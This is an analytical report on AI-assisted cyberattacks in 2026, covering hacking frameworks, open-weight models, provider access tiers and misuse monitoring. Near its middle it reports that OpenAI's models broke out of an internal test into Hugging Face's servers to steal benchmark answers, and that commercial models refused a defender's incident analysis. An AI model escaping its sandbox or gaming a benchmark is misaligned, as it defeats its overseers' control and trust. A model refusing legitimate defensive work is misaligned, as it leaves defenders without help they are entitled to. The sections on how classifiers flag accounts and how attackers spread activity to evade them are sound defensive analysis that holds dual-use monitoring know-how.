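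These counts don't measure how many consoles criminals were running. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of some 1,400 exposed copies ran alongside other malicious tools. That makes at least 140 copies suspicious, but professional testers sometimes use the same tools as criminals. The counts also omit consoles hidden behind a firewall, and the FBI thinks the total number of installations is probably much higher than the number exposed.

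The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI, the framework behind the attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, in late September. It withdrew the free version two months later because attackers were using it. By then, other developers had made more than 1,300 copies, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), and some remain available. ThreatBook warned users to question whether such copies were safe. A stranger who modifies a hacking tool can also make it steal from anyone who runs it, including criminals.

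In Booz Allen's test, a weak model rivalled the leading one once it had a framework, which suggests that a free copy of a framework can make a cheap model much more capable. Developers can also modify a framework for particular crimes. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes a version of ARTEX that attackers used to find cloud credentials.

### Which models do attackers choose?

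ARTEX can work with almost any model, so its users' choices give some idea of what attackers want. The FBI writes that Chinese models were the most common on consoles that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It says this is because the models are capable enough, cost relatively little and have no obvious guardrails against this kind of work.

Some attackers may instead have chosen DeepSeek because it was the easiest service for them to access. About 80% of the consoles whose language Intezer could identify used the Chinese version of ARTEX. That doesn't prove their users were in China, but people there can use DeepSeek easily, whereas American companies restrict access from there. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the models chosen on the English and Chinese versions. If attackers using the English version also preferred DeepSeek, price and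 weak guardrails would be the better explanation.

The finding is also weaker evidence about open-weight models than it seems. ARTEX connects to outside providers, so an attacker who picks a DeepSeek model may well be sending requests to a company's servers rather than running the model on their own hardware. That company could in principle watch for misuse, as Anthropic does. Open weights still make a difference because any hosting company can offer the same model, so an attacker banned by one host can easily switch to another.

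### Two effects of falling costs

Attackers today often choose cheap models with abilities that were expensive a year or two ago. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects that follow as better chips and training methods make it cheaper to train a model of a given standard. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford to reach that standard, and the "performance effect" is that every developer gets a better model for the same money. The developers with the largest budgets therefore tend to reach new abilities first, even while older abilities spread.

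Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion today and that the cost halves every year. A developer with a budget *B* can then afford it after

log₂($1 billion / *B*) years.

If the cost of training a given model halves every year, a developer with $125 million has to wait three years to train a model that costs $1 billion today, and a group with $1 million has to wait about ten. But after three years, a developer that keeps spending $1 billion on each new model can train one that would have cost $8 billion at the start, so the smaller developer will still be behind.

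The developers with the most money will usually see a dangerous ability before anyone else has it, so they can test for it and warn governments and defenders. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that this makes it particularly important for those developers to share what they learn. The ability will still spread eventually, so the warning is useful only if somebody acts on it in time.

Most attackers never pay the training costs that the argument describes. In the example, a criminal group with $1 million would have to wait ten years to train the model on its own. If the developer with $125 million publishes its weights, the group gets the ability after three years for the price of running the model. The wait therefore depends mainly on when the richest developer willing to publish can reach the ability, and hardly at all on criminals' budgets.

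Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the wait further. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling American models on a huge scale and in breach of the terms of use. The agencies write that this lets the companies develop models significantly faster and more cheaply. If distillation halved the training cost in the example, the smaller developer would need two years instead of three. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore doesn't stop others from copying some of its abilities, because every customer can record its answers.

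### How far behind are open-weight models?

In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. It combined the results of many benchmarks into a single index of ability and measured how long open-weight models took to match the leading closed models.

That estimate is more than a year old, and the lag may have changed. It also describes general ability, so the lag for hacking could be longer or shorter. Developers sometimes train their models to score highly on well-known benchmarks, which would make a lagging model look closer than it is. And the method compares only models that the public can use. If a company tests a model internally for six months before selling it, an open-weight model that matches it three months after its release is nine months behind what the company had.

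A difference of a few months in how quickly open-weight models catch up could matter a great deal for defenders. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network in results published on 1 December 2026. If open-weight models lag by three months, one that could do the same might appear around March 2027. If they lag by a year, companies would have until December 2027 to prepare.

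Attackers don't always need the best model, though. DeepSeek's cheap models were evidently good enough for many of the attacks in 2026. A clinic with an unpatched server is already vulnerable to attackers using models that lag behind the best ones.

### The dispute over open weights

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that open-weight models in particular could lead to widespread and potentially devastating cyberattacks. Forlini reports that Amodei and others think governments may need to restrict how people distribute and use them. Much of the concern is that nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Users can also remove its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can still add safeguards or switch it off if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

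Supporters of open release reply that researchers can study a model's security properly only if they can examine and change it. They add that a hospital running a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to another company, and that a foreign government can't suddenly cut off its access. They also argue that defenders gain more than attackers do, since a model they control won't refuse to look at malicious code. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, turned to a Chinese one when a closed model refused to help it fight off an attack.

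Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Hugging Face's business depends on open ones. Their arguments are easier to judge by the marginal risk of each new release, the test Kapoor and colleagues proposed.

The fact that open weights cannot be recalled matters most for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous ability. Once people can download that model, releasing a second one of equal ability adds very little risk. But models rarely arrive in such clear steps, and small additions to risk accumulate. A rule would therefore have to compare each model with a fixed level of ability, such as solving a particular practice network, rather than with the previous release.

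The warning about widespread attacks is harder to assess, because attackers also use closed models. Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts in a year, and Claude turned up in several of the largest campaigns. The added risk of an open-weight model is what it offers beyond those accounts. Suppose that an attempt costs $4 in model use and that a replacement for a banned account costs $100. An attacker who makes *n* attempts before each ban pays

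$4 + $100/*n*

per attempt. If the provider takes 50 attempts to notice, each one costs $6, so an equally good open-weight model with the same running costs would save the attacker only $2. If the provider notices after two, each attempt costs $54, and the open-weight model saves $50. The better closed providers become at catching misuse, the more an open-weight alternative adds. Low marginal risk today may partly reflect weak safeguards elsewhere.

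This calculation leaves out differences in ability between models. An attacker may put up with bans to use a better closed model, though that advantage shrinks as open models catch up.

The benefits of open release need the same test. Independence is a real benefit, but a restriction would leave much of it intact, because nobody can take back the models that hospitals and governments have already downloaded. They would lose future improvements. Security research also depends less on the newest models than its supporters sometimes imply, because much work on how models fail can use older ones. It would suffer more if researchers needed to study an ability that only the newest models had. A closed provider could then give them special access, though on its own terms.

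Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights, because the provider's rules, rather than a lack of ability, stopped the closed model from helping. If the provider had already approved Hugging Face as a defender, the company might not have needed to switch to an open-weight model. But a small organisation in the middle of an attack can't wait for approval, and a downloaded model is available immediately. No one has counted how often open-weight models help defenders and how often they help attackers, so the claim that defenders gain more is unproven.

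On balance, the case for restricting models that are already public is very weak. The case for caution is much stronger for the first open-weight release at a new level of hacking ability, because that release adds the most risk and no one can undo it. Any such restriction would have to cover Chinese developers to have much effect. If only American companies withheld such models, attackers who already prefer DeepSeek would be little affected, while American defenders would have fewer models.

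## Can access tiers keep the strongest abilities from attackers?

A company that runs models on its own servers can decide who uses which abilities, but nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. An access tier is a level of ability open only to users who meet conditions such as having a verified identity and a legitimate purpose. Tiers suit computer security because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A tester who wants to prove that a hospital's server is vulnerable needs a working exploit, just as a thief does, so a provider that looks only at the request has to help both or refuse both.

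### How a tier works

Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. Fable's strong safeguards allow the company to sell it to everyone, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When those safeguards flag a request about hacking, most Claude applications pass it to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams that want Mythos have to apply for access.

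Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes an access scheme that the company expanded to three tiers in October. An independent researcher applying for the lowest tier, Defense Access, shows a government photo ID, describes the work, and may have to take a live selfie. A company also gives its registration number and confirms that it protects its accounts, for instance by replacing access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

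Red Team Access requires much more evidence, because it lets people write attack tools and use them on systems whose owners have agreed. The applicant company must confirm that it runs background checks. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. The target for reviews is two weeks, but high demand has slowed them. Applicants for Specialized Access must also show that they have permission to test systems such as power grids, and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no deadline.

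OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now goes by the name Daybreak and has two tiers above ordinary access, OpenAI explains.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks, writing exploits |
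| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests, controlled research on flaws |

Approval doesn't remove every restriction. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference in all three tiers, and warns approved users that they may still get refusals for permitted work. A security firm approved for a tier needs a second approval before it can use Claude for clients. OpenAI bars users from testing systems without permission and from passing their access to anyone else.

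Approved users can also lose access. Anthropic keeps their data by default to look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Individuals in OpenAI's scheme need a physical security key. Those who remove their only key from the account can lose their approval and must then verify their identity again.

### From a closed list to applications

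The two companies began 2026 with different approaches. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in model use. A week later, OpenAI added levels to its own scheme, in which users who pass stricter verification get more powerful abilities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as an attempt to make defensive tools more widely available than Anthropic had.

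The schemes have since become more alike. Anthropic now takes applications from anyone with a paid account and is moving the Glasswing members into Specialized Access. OpenAI has added conditions for access to its strongest abilities. Its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval on top of Daybreak Red.

Anthropic and OpenAI still treat individuals differently. A freelance researcher with Anthropic's Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, the company's most capable model for security work, with safeguards adjusted for defensive tasks. With OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, the same researcher gets fewer refusals only from older models such as GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users. Anthropic thus relies more on limiting the kind of work individuals can do, while OpenAI relies more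 on limiting which models they can use with fewer refusals.

### What governments have done

The US government has used restricted models, helped decide who gets them, and once had access cut off. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, so American defenders lost them too.

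The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way past Fable's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. This is only Anthropic's account, and the company had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute. Both models were available again by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier stopped the method in more than 99% of cases.

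OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. The administration at first asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until it could give assurances about its safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Officials have meanwhile used the restricted models themselves. In a government test, Mythos found flaws in classified American systems (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

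Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The June order strengthens the case for such a process, whether or not the concern behind it was justified. A tier is useful to a hospital only if the hospital can rely on having access during an attack, and this one became unavailable overnight and stayed that way for almost three weeks.

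### What a head start is worth

The main argument for tiers is that they give defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same abilities. Unfixed flaws decline by the same halving formula as unpatched systems. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months and comparable ability becomes freely available after six months, there is time for three halvings, which leave 125 out of 1,000 flaws unfixed. If attackers catch up after three months, about 354 are left, and after a year about 16.

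In practice, defenders would be somewhat worse off. A flaw that a developer fixes on the last day of the six months is still open almost everywhere, because organisations have yet to install the patch. At Verizon's median of 43 days to do so, a typical organisation would have only the fixes from roughly the first four and a half months in place by the deadline, leaving about a fifth of the flaws open instead of an eighth. Programmers would also keep introducing flaws. If they added 50 a month, about 250 flaws, old and new, would remain unfixed after six months, even before allowing for slow installation.

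Restricting access also keeps out some defenders, which can slow repairs. Suppose defenders would fix half of the remaining flaws every two months if everyone had the model, but would take six months to fix the first half if access were restricted. To compare the two policies, count one "flaw-month" for each month in which attackers with the new ability can use one unfixed flaw.

With 1,000 flaws and a general release, attackers get about 2,900 flaw-months in total (a flaw-month is one flaw open to attackers for one month). If a tier keeps the ability from them for six months, 500 flaws are left when everyone gets it, and attackers get about 1,450 flaw-months, half as many. But if attackers have had a comparable model all along, the tier has only slowed the repairs, and they get about 5,800, twice as many as with a general release. In this example, restricting access reduces the expected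 total only if the chance of keeping attackers out for all six months is above two-thirds.

That threshold depends on how much the restriction slows repairs. If the people with access would have done nearly all the fixing anyway, defenders lose very little when a tier fails. This is the best argument for Anthropic's choice of Glasswing members. Most of the launch partners make or maintain software that other people rely on, and by June the users of Mythos Preview had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws, according to TechSpot.

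### How long the head start lasted

Glasswing's lead over other companies was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced the project. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 120. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), an essay by an independent software developer, reports these figures. From late April, then, only OpenAI's safeguards stood between attackers and a model that solved about three-quarters as many of these tasks as Mythos Preview.

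In mid-June, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight competitor, GLM-5.2. Forlini cites a report that it was on a par with GPT-5.5. If that was also true for hacking, attackers had a model close to Mythos Preview in ability, without effective safeguards, about ten weeks after Glasswing began. If defenders fixed half of the remaining flaws every two months, they would still have had about 45% left to fix by then.

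That is probably too pessimistic, since a model can match another on general tests and still be worse at writing exploits. But six months now looks generous, and Epoch AI's older estimate of the open-weight lag was about three months. Anthropic itself wrote in April that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread.

A short head start can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix the most important flaws. Spending the first week repairing a browser that a billion people use does more good than repairing a thousand obscure programs over half a year. The calculation above leaves out this difference because it counts every flaw equally.

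### Who waits longest

Large technology companies got access to Mythos Preview in April. A dental clinic could not apply for it and had no employee who could have used it. The clinic still benefited indirectly, because its computers run operating systems and browsers made by companies with access. That benefit did not extend to its booking software if the maker was a six-person firm unknown to Anthropic.

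Such a firm can apply now to Defense Access, which is open to individuals as well as companies and doesn't require accreditation. Anthropic has also offered US state and local governments up to $15 million in credits, with awards of up to $100,000 for smaller applicants, according to Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026). That is enough for only 150 awards of $100,000. Recipients would still need someone who can check the model's findings and install the repairs.

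A clinic would more realistically hire a security firm. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude on customers' behalf if their staff run the model and review the results. It does not yet approve security products that let customers instruct the model themselves. This closes an obvious way for attackers to get access through a reseller, but every customer then needs some of a scarce specialist's time.

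Poorer countries face further obstacles. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key. Anthropic plans to extend Glasswing to more organisations overseas. Until then, a tax office in a poor country gets the repaired version of Linux like everyone else, but nobody on the list is responsible for the program its own staff wrote to process tax returns. Local software like this benefits least from a head start reserved for big companies, and it may have the fewest defenders when an attack comes later.

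The June order gives foreign governments another reason to be wary. A power company in Brazil that wants Specialized Access must accept a review involving the US government, which might later withdraw the model from every foreigner at once. Some will prefer a weaker model that they control.

### Who decides, and what happens when the check fails

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who counts as a defender, and both have a commercial interest in the decision. Two of the Glasswing launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so their competitors had reason to resent a list they couldn't apply to join. Published criteria are fairer than a list, but the AI company still interprets them. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. When a technical error affected OpenAI's verification of some Daybreak Blue users, the company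 apologised, removed their access and invited them to reapply, without promising to restore it.

Rejected applicants to Anthropic's scheme can reapply after seven days, which helps those who sent the wrong document but not those who disagree with the decision. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. If that body also heard appeals, a small firm could appeal to someone other than the company that rejected it. Letting a government decide would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but after June few foreign applicants would see a government as neutral.

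A strict check also gives attackers a reason to steal access from someone who has passed it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a few members of a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating.

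More leaks are likely as the tiers grow. About 150 organisations received Mythos Preview, according to TechSpot. If each filled the 25 places that Specialized Access now allows, 3,750 people would have access to the strongest abilities. Even if each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing an account to a thief or lending it to a friend, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 98%.

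But one leak is much less harmful than a general release. A provider can close a stolen account, and a thief can't attack thousands of targets through it without risking discovery. Anthropic's limits on access keys also shorten the time a stolen key works. From 15 December 2026, even its lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys, which are the easiest kind to steal and use elsewhere. These measures do nothing to stop an approved employee from deliberately misusing the model. Background checks for the upper tiers are meant to reduce that risk, but Anthropic relies on each organisation to confirm that it has done them.

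### Hugging Face, July 2026

The most discussed safeguard failure of 2026 hindered a defender. From 9 to 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The company's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff then asked leading commercial models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The models refused much of the work because the log contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

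The staff switched to GLM-5.2, running on the company's own computers. They finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would normally have taken, without sending any stolen credentials to another company. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the models that had refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, took the case as proof that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Hugging Face, however, wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission".

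Verified access would probably have solved most of the problem if Hugging Face had applied beforehand. Anthropic already had a verification scheme in July, which it described as a free program for Opus and Sonnet. An approved company could therefore have expected fewer refusals from Opus, though not from Fable. Defense Access now specifically covers analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Hugging Face is also well known, so it would have had little trouble proving its identity.

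Applying during the attack would have been far less useful, because even today's two-day target is longer than the whole analysis took. A provider could create an emergency route where a national cyber agency vouches for a victim and the provider relaxes its safeguards for a day. Attackers would then try to pose as victims, so the route should cover analyzing an attack but not writing new exploits.

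Approval would also not have resolved the question of confidentiality. The log referred to Hugging Face's credentials, and under its scheme Anthropic had to retain customers' data. A company that won't send such material to anyone needs to run a model on its own machines, whatever its access tier.

Most defenders would benefit more from fewer mistaken refusals in the ordinary model than from a better application form, since few people apply for special access before they need it. Willison found that Fable 5 refused to proofread his essay about the attack and passed him to a weaker model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says that its safeguards are as strong as before. If so, many more defenders can now get help without special access.

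Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had broken out of an internal test and into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to ExploitGym. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual classifiers to measure how well the models could hack. It has since admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber. Rules about which customers can use a model could not have prevented this attack, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

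## What can monitoring catch, and what does it miss?

With an access tier, the provider checks people before they start, but once they have an account, the provider has to recognise misuse from how they use it.

### From a blocked request to a ban

The first check is usually a classifier, software that labels requests as likely or unlikely misuse and can block them immediately. When it flags a request, the provider may also review the account's history and other accounts that seem to belong to the same person. If the pattern still looks like misuse, a human investigator takes over. The provider may then ban the accounts and warn victims, other companies or the authorities.

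Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that went through most of these steps. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more transmissible. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute. That worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. They found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the requests, and told other AI companies and government authorities.

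The ban only briefly delayed the platform's operator, who was back within days and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. Claude then gave the virus researchers editorial help with their results. The block achieved more, because it led the developers to route sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, which prevented this misuse of Claude but didn't stop the research.

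### How late do providers catch misuse?

Anthropic's report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Some had already done a lot of damage. Criminals who stole a key to Claude from one victim used it for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain that they broke into. A lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against political organisations using only stolen keys. The activist targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14.

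Propaganda is easier to catch early because a provider can see people writing it before they publish it. Anthropic removed an advertising company's account that had filled about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little visible response from readers. An intrusion by an AI agent gives no similar warning, because the agent breaks in during the same session it receives its instructions. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A review that takes a day would be too late to protect that company, though it may protect later targets.

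Providers don't find every case themselves. Anthropic first learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from a group of outside investigators. OpenAI discovered a fake think tank and a much wider campaign while investigating some AI-written social media posts, according to its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

None of this shows what share of misuse providers catch, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and nobody can count the attackers it never noticed. The company found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards. Attackers may have avoided those models, or they may have hidden better. There is some evidence of avoidance. According to Anthropic, staff at the Chinese company Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and switched to an older Claude model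 because they thought its safeguards were weaker.

### A million accounts and a hundred attackers

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share much more than catching the last attacker would, because it would remove about 9,000 false alarms instead of adding one true one.

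An investigator who spent half an hour on each alarm would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. Providers therefore run quicker checks before an investigator sees an alarm. Suppose an automated review of each flagged account's history still flags 90% of the attackers and clears 98% of the innocent users. Suppose also that an investigator then recognises 95% of the remaining attackers and wrongly judges 1% of the remaining innocent users to be attackers.

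| After this stage | Attackers still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Review of account history | 89 | 200 | 31% |
| Human investigation | 85 | 2 | 98% |

The investigator now has 289 accounts to examine, which takes about 145 hours. The later stages that shortened the list also cleared 14 attackers whom the classifier had caught. When checks run in sequence, an attacker who passes any one of them escapes. Adding up several signals, as Guru and colleagues did in their risk score, avoids this problem.

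Account history is useful because a single request contains so little evidence. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

chance of at least one flag. A provider that investigated everyone with a flag would be investigating most of its busy customers. But only about 0.4% of those customers would collect five or more flags. An attacker who also sent 1,000 requests would almost certainly collect five, even if the classifier recognised only one malicious request in fifty. Someone who spread the work over many accounts could stay below five on each, which is why providers look for accounts that share infrastructure.

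These calculations assume that mistakes are independent, but often they aren't. If the review of account history goes wrong for the same reasons as the classifier, it might clear only half of the innocent users and leave about 5,000 for the investigator. People who test network security for a living would cause this problem, because their whole history looks like an attacker's.

### When the words look innocent

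Testing a website's login page for weaknesses is legal if the owner has agreed and usually a crime if not, but a classifier can't tell from the wording of a request whether the owner has agreed. Sometimes even knowing who sent the request doesn't settle whether it is legitimate. Anthropic describes an attacker who broke into and extorted two companies and also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them.

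Other kinds of misuse look harmless when each exchange is read on its own. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas advertised as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The company's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the company profited from it. A Russian buyer of restricted equipment asked Claude for price quotes and supplier searches, much as any purchasing department might.

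A stricter classifier would often do harm too, by blocking useful research. Anthropic deliberately let two researchers work on venoms and toxins largely unimpeded, because the same work can lead to painkillers. It later banned them for using Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it, and concluded that a classifier alone can't allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such fields. Anthropic wants to offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to vetted users.

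Identity checks supply some of the missing evidence by showing who someone is, but they don't show whose network that person is testing. A provider could ask testers to prove that they control a website by placing a code on it, as search engines do with site owners. This check wouldn't work for a company analysing malicious software, and an attacker who had already taken over the site would pass it.

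Agents should make monitoring easier in one respect, because they send the result of every action back to the model. A person who asks a chatbot for advice may never mention what happened next. With an agent, the provider can see the name of the attacked network, the files on it and sometimes the stolen data, which is how Anthropic could count victims and warn some of them.

### Privacy and mistaken bans

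A provider can review an account's history only if it has kept the records. Some business customers pay for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store what they send. The platform for virus researchers used such a service to hide its content, and after the bans, its users could still reach Claude through partners with the same arrangement. Anthropic now argues that providing advanced biological abilities safely requires at least some data retention.

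Retention creates privacy risks for everyone else. If a hospital asks a model about its patients, a thief could steal the stored questions or a court could demand them. The provider's staff may also read things that nobody meant to show them. Anthropic found that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company had typed working passwords into what the engineer thought was Moonshot's model, and Anthropic's investigators could see them. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

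A provider can limit this without giving up monitoring. It could keep flagged conversations for months and delete the rest after a few weeks, or require a second employee's approval before anyone reads a customer's messages. Short retention works well for catching a three-hour intrusion but badly for a six-month campaign, so the best retention period depends on which the provider most wants to catch.

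The harm from wrongful bans depends on when the provider acts. In the example above, banning everyone the classifier flags would remove 99 attackers and 9,999 innocent users. Waiting for the investigator would remove 85 attackers and two innocent users. A blocked request is a nuisance, but a clinic whose booking system depends on the model could lose a day's appointments to a ban. It therefore makes sense for a provider to block requests quickly, even on weak evidence, but to wait for strong evidence before banning a user, and to offer an appeal to somebody who didn't make the first decision.

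When an attacker uses a stolen key, the account belongs to a victim, and cancelling the key cuts off both the thief and the owner, who may not know why. In fraud, the person typing may also be a victim. OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam network where some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, though it could not establish any individual's circumstances. Closing such an account may stop a fraud, but the provider can then no longer see messages from someone who may be a prisoner, so it has good reason to contact the authorities before the ban as well as after it.

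### Models that no provider can see

A provider cannot monitor an open-weight model that an attacker runs on a private computer. In Mali, for example, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the design but did not affect the finished platform, because it runs on local models.

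People who can't see an attacker's conversations with a model may still detect the attack. In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who had planned a large-scale attack using a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool. Google's researchers didn't think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, but they obtained the attack code and were highly confident from its style that some AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. Their warning to the software's maker may have prevented the attack. An attacker could remove such clues, though, by tidying up the code.

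A private model also needs hardware to run on. If the attacker rents the hardware, the cloud company knows who pays and how much computing they use, and it can see connections to other networks. But it usually can't tell a hacking agent from a legitimate testing tool without inspecting the customer's data. If the attacker owns the hardware, defenders can monitor only the traffic. Victims and decoy servers can record that traffic whichever model produced it, and a command every few seconds for two hours suggests that no person is typing.

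Each of these observers sees a different part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and may involve several AI models. Some of it involves no AI at all. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees in Latin America appear to have written much of a Russian front organisation's published material without knowing whom they worked for. Banning the operation's ChatGPT accounts didn't stop them from writing.

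Sharing information can join these partial views. Anthropic watched Russian spies use Claude to run an operation that reached some of its targets through hotel Wi-Fi, and Microsoft independently described the hotel attacks in July. Neither company could have seen the whole operation alone. But shared information can go out of date quickly. In this case, the spies' agents checked whether security products recognised their malicious software and rebuilt it whenever one did. A description of how the group works would therefore stay useful longer than a description of the file, which might be useless by the next day.

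Leading American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It covers flaws in AI systems, attempts to manipulate models or access them without authorisation, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement. It also named no Chinese signatory, although models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were the most common on the ARTEX consoles that attackers controlled.

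### Do companies have to report misuse?

Two American states require AI developers to report serious incidents, but these laws cover very little of the misuse described so far. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

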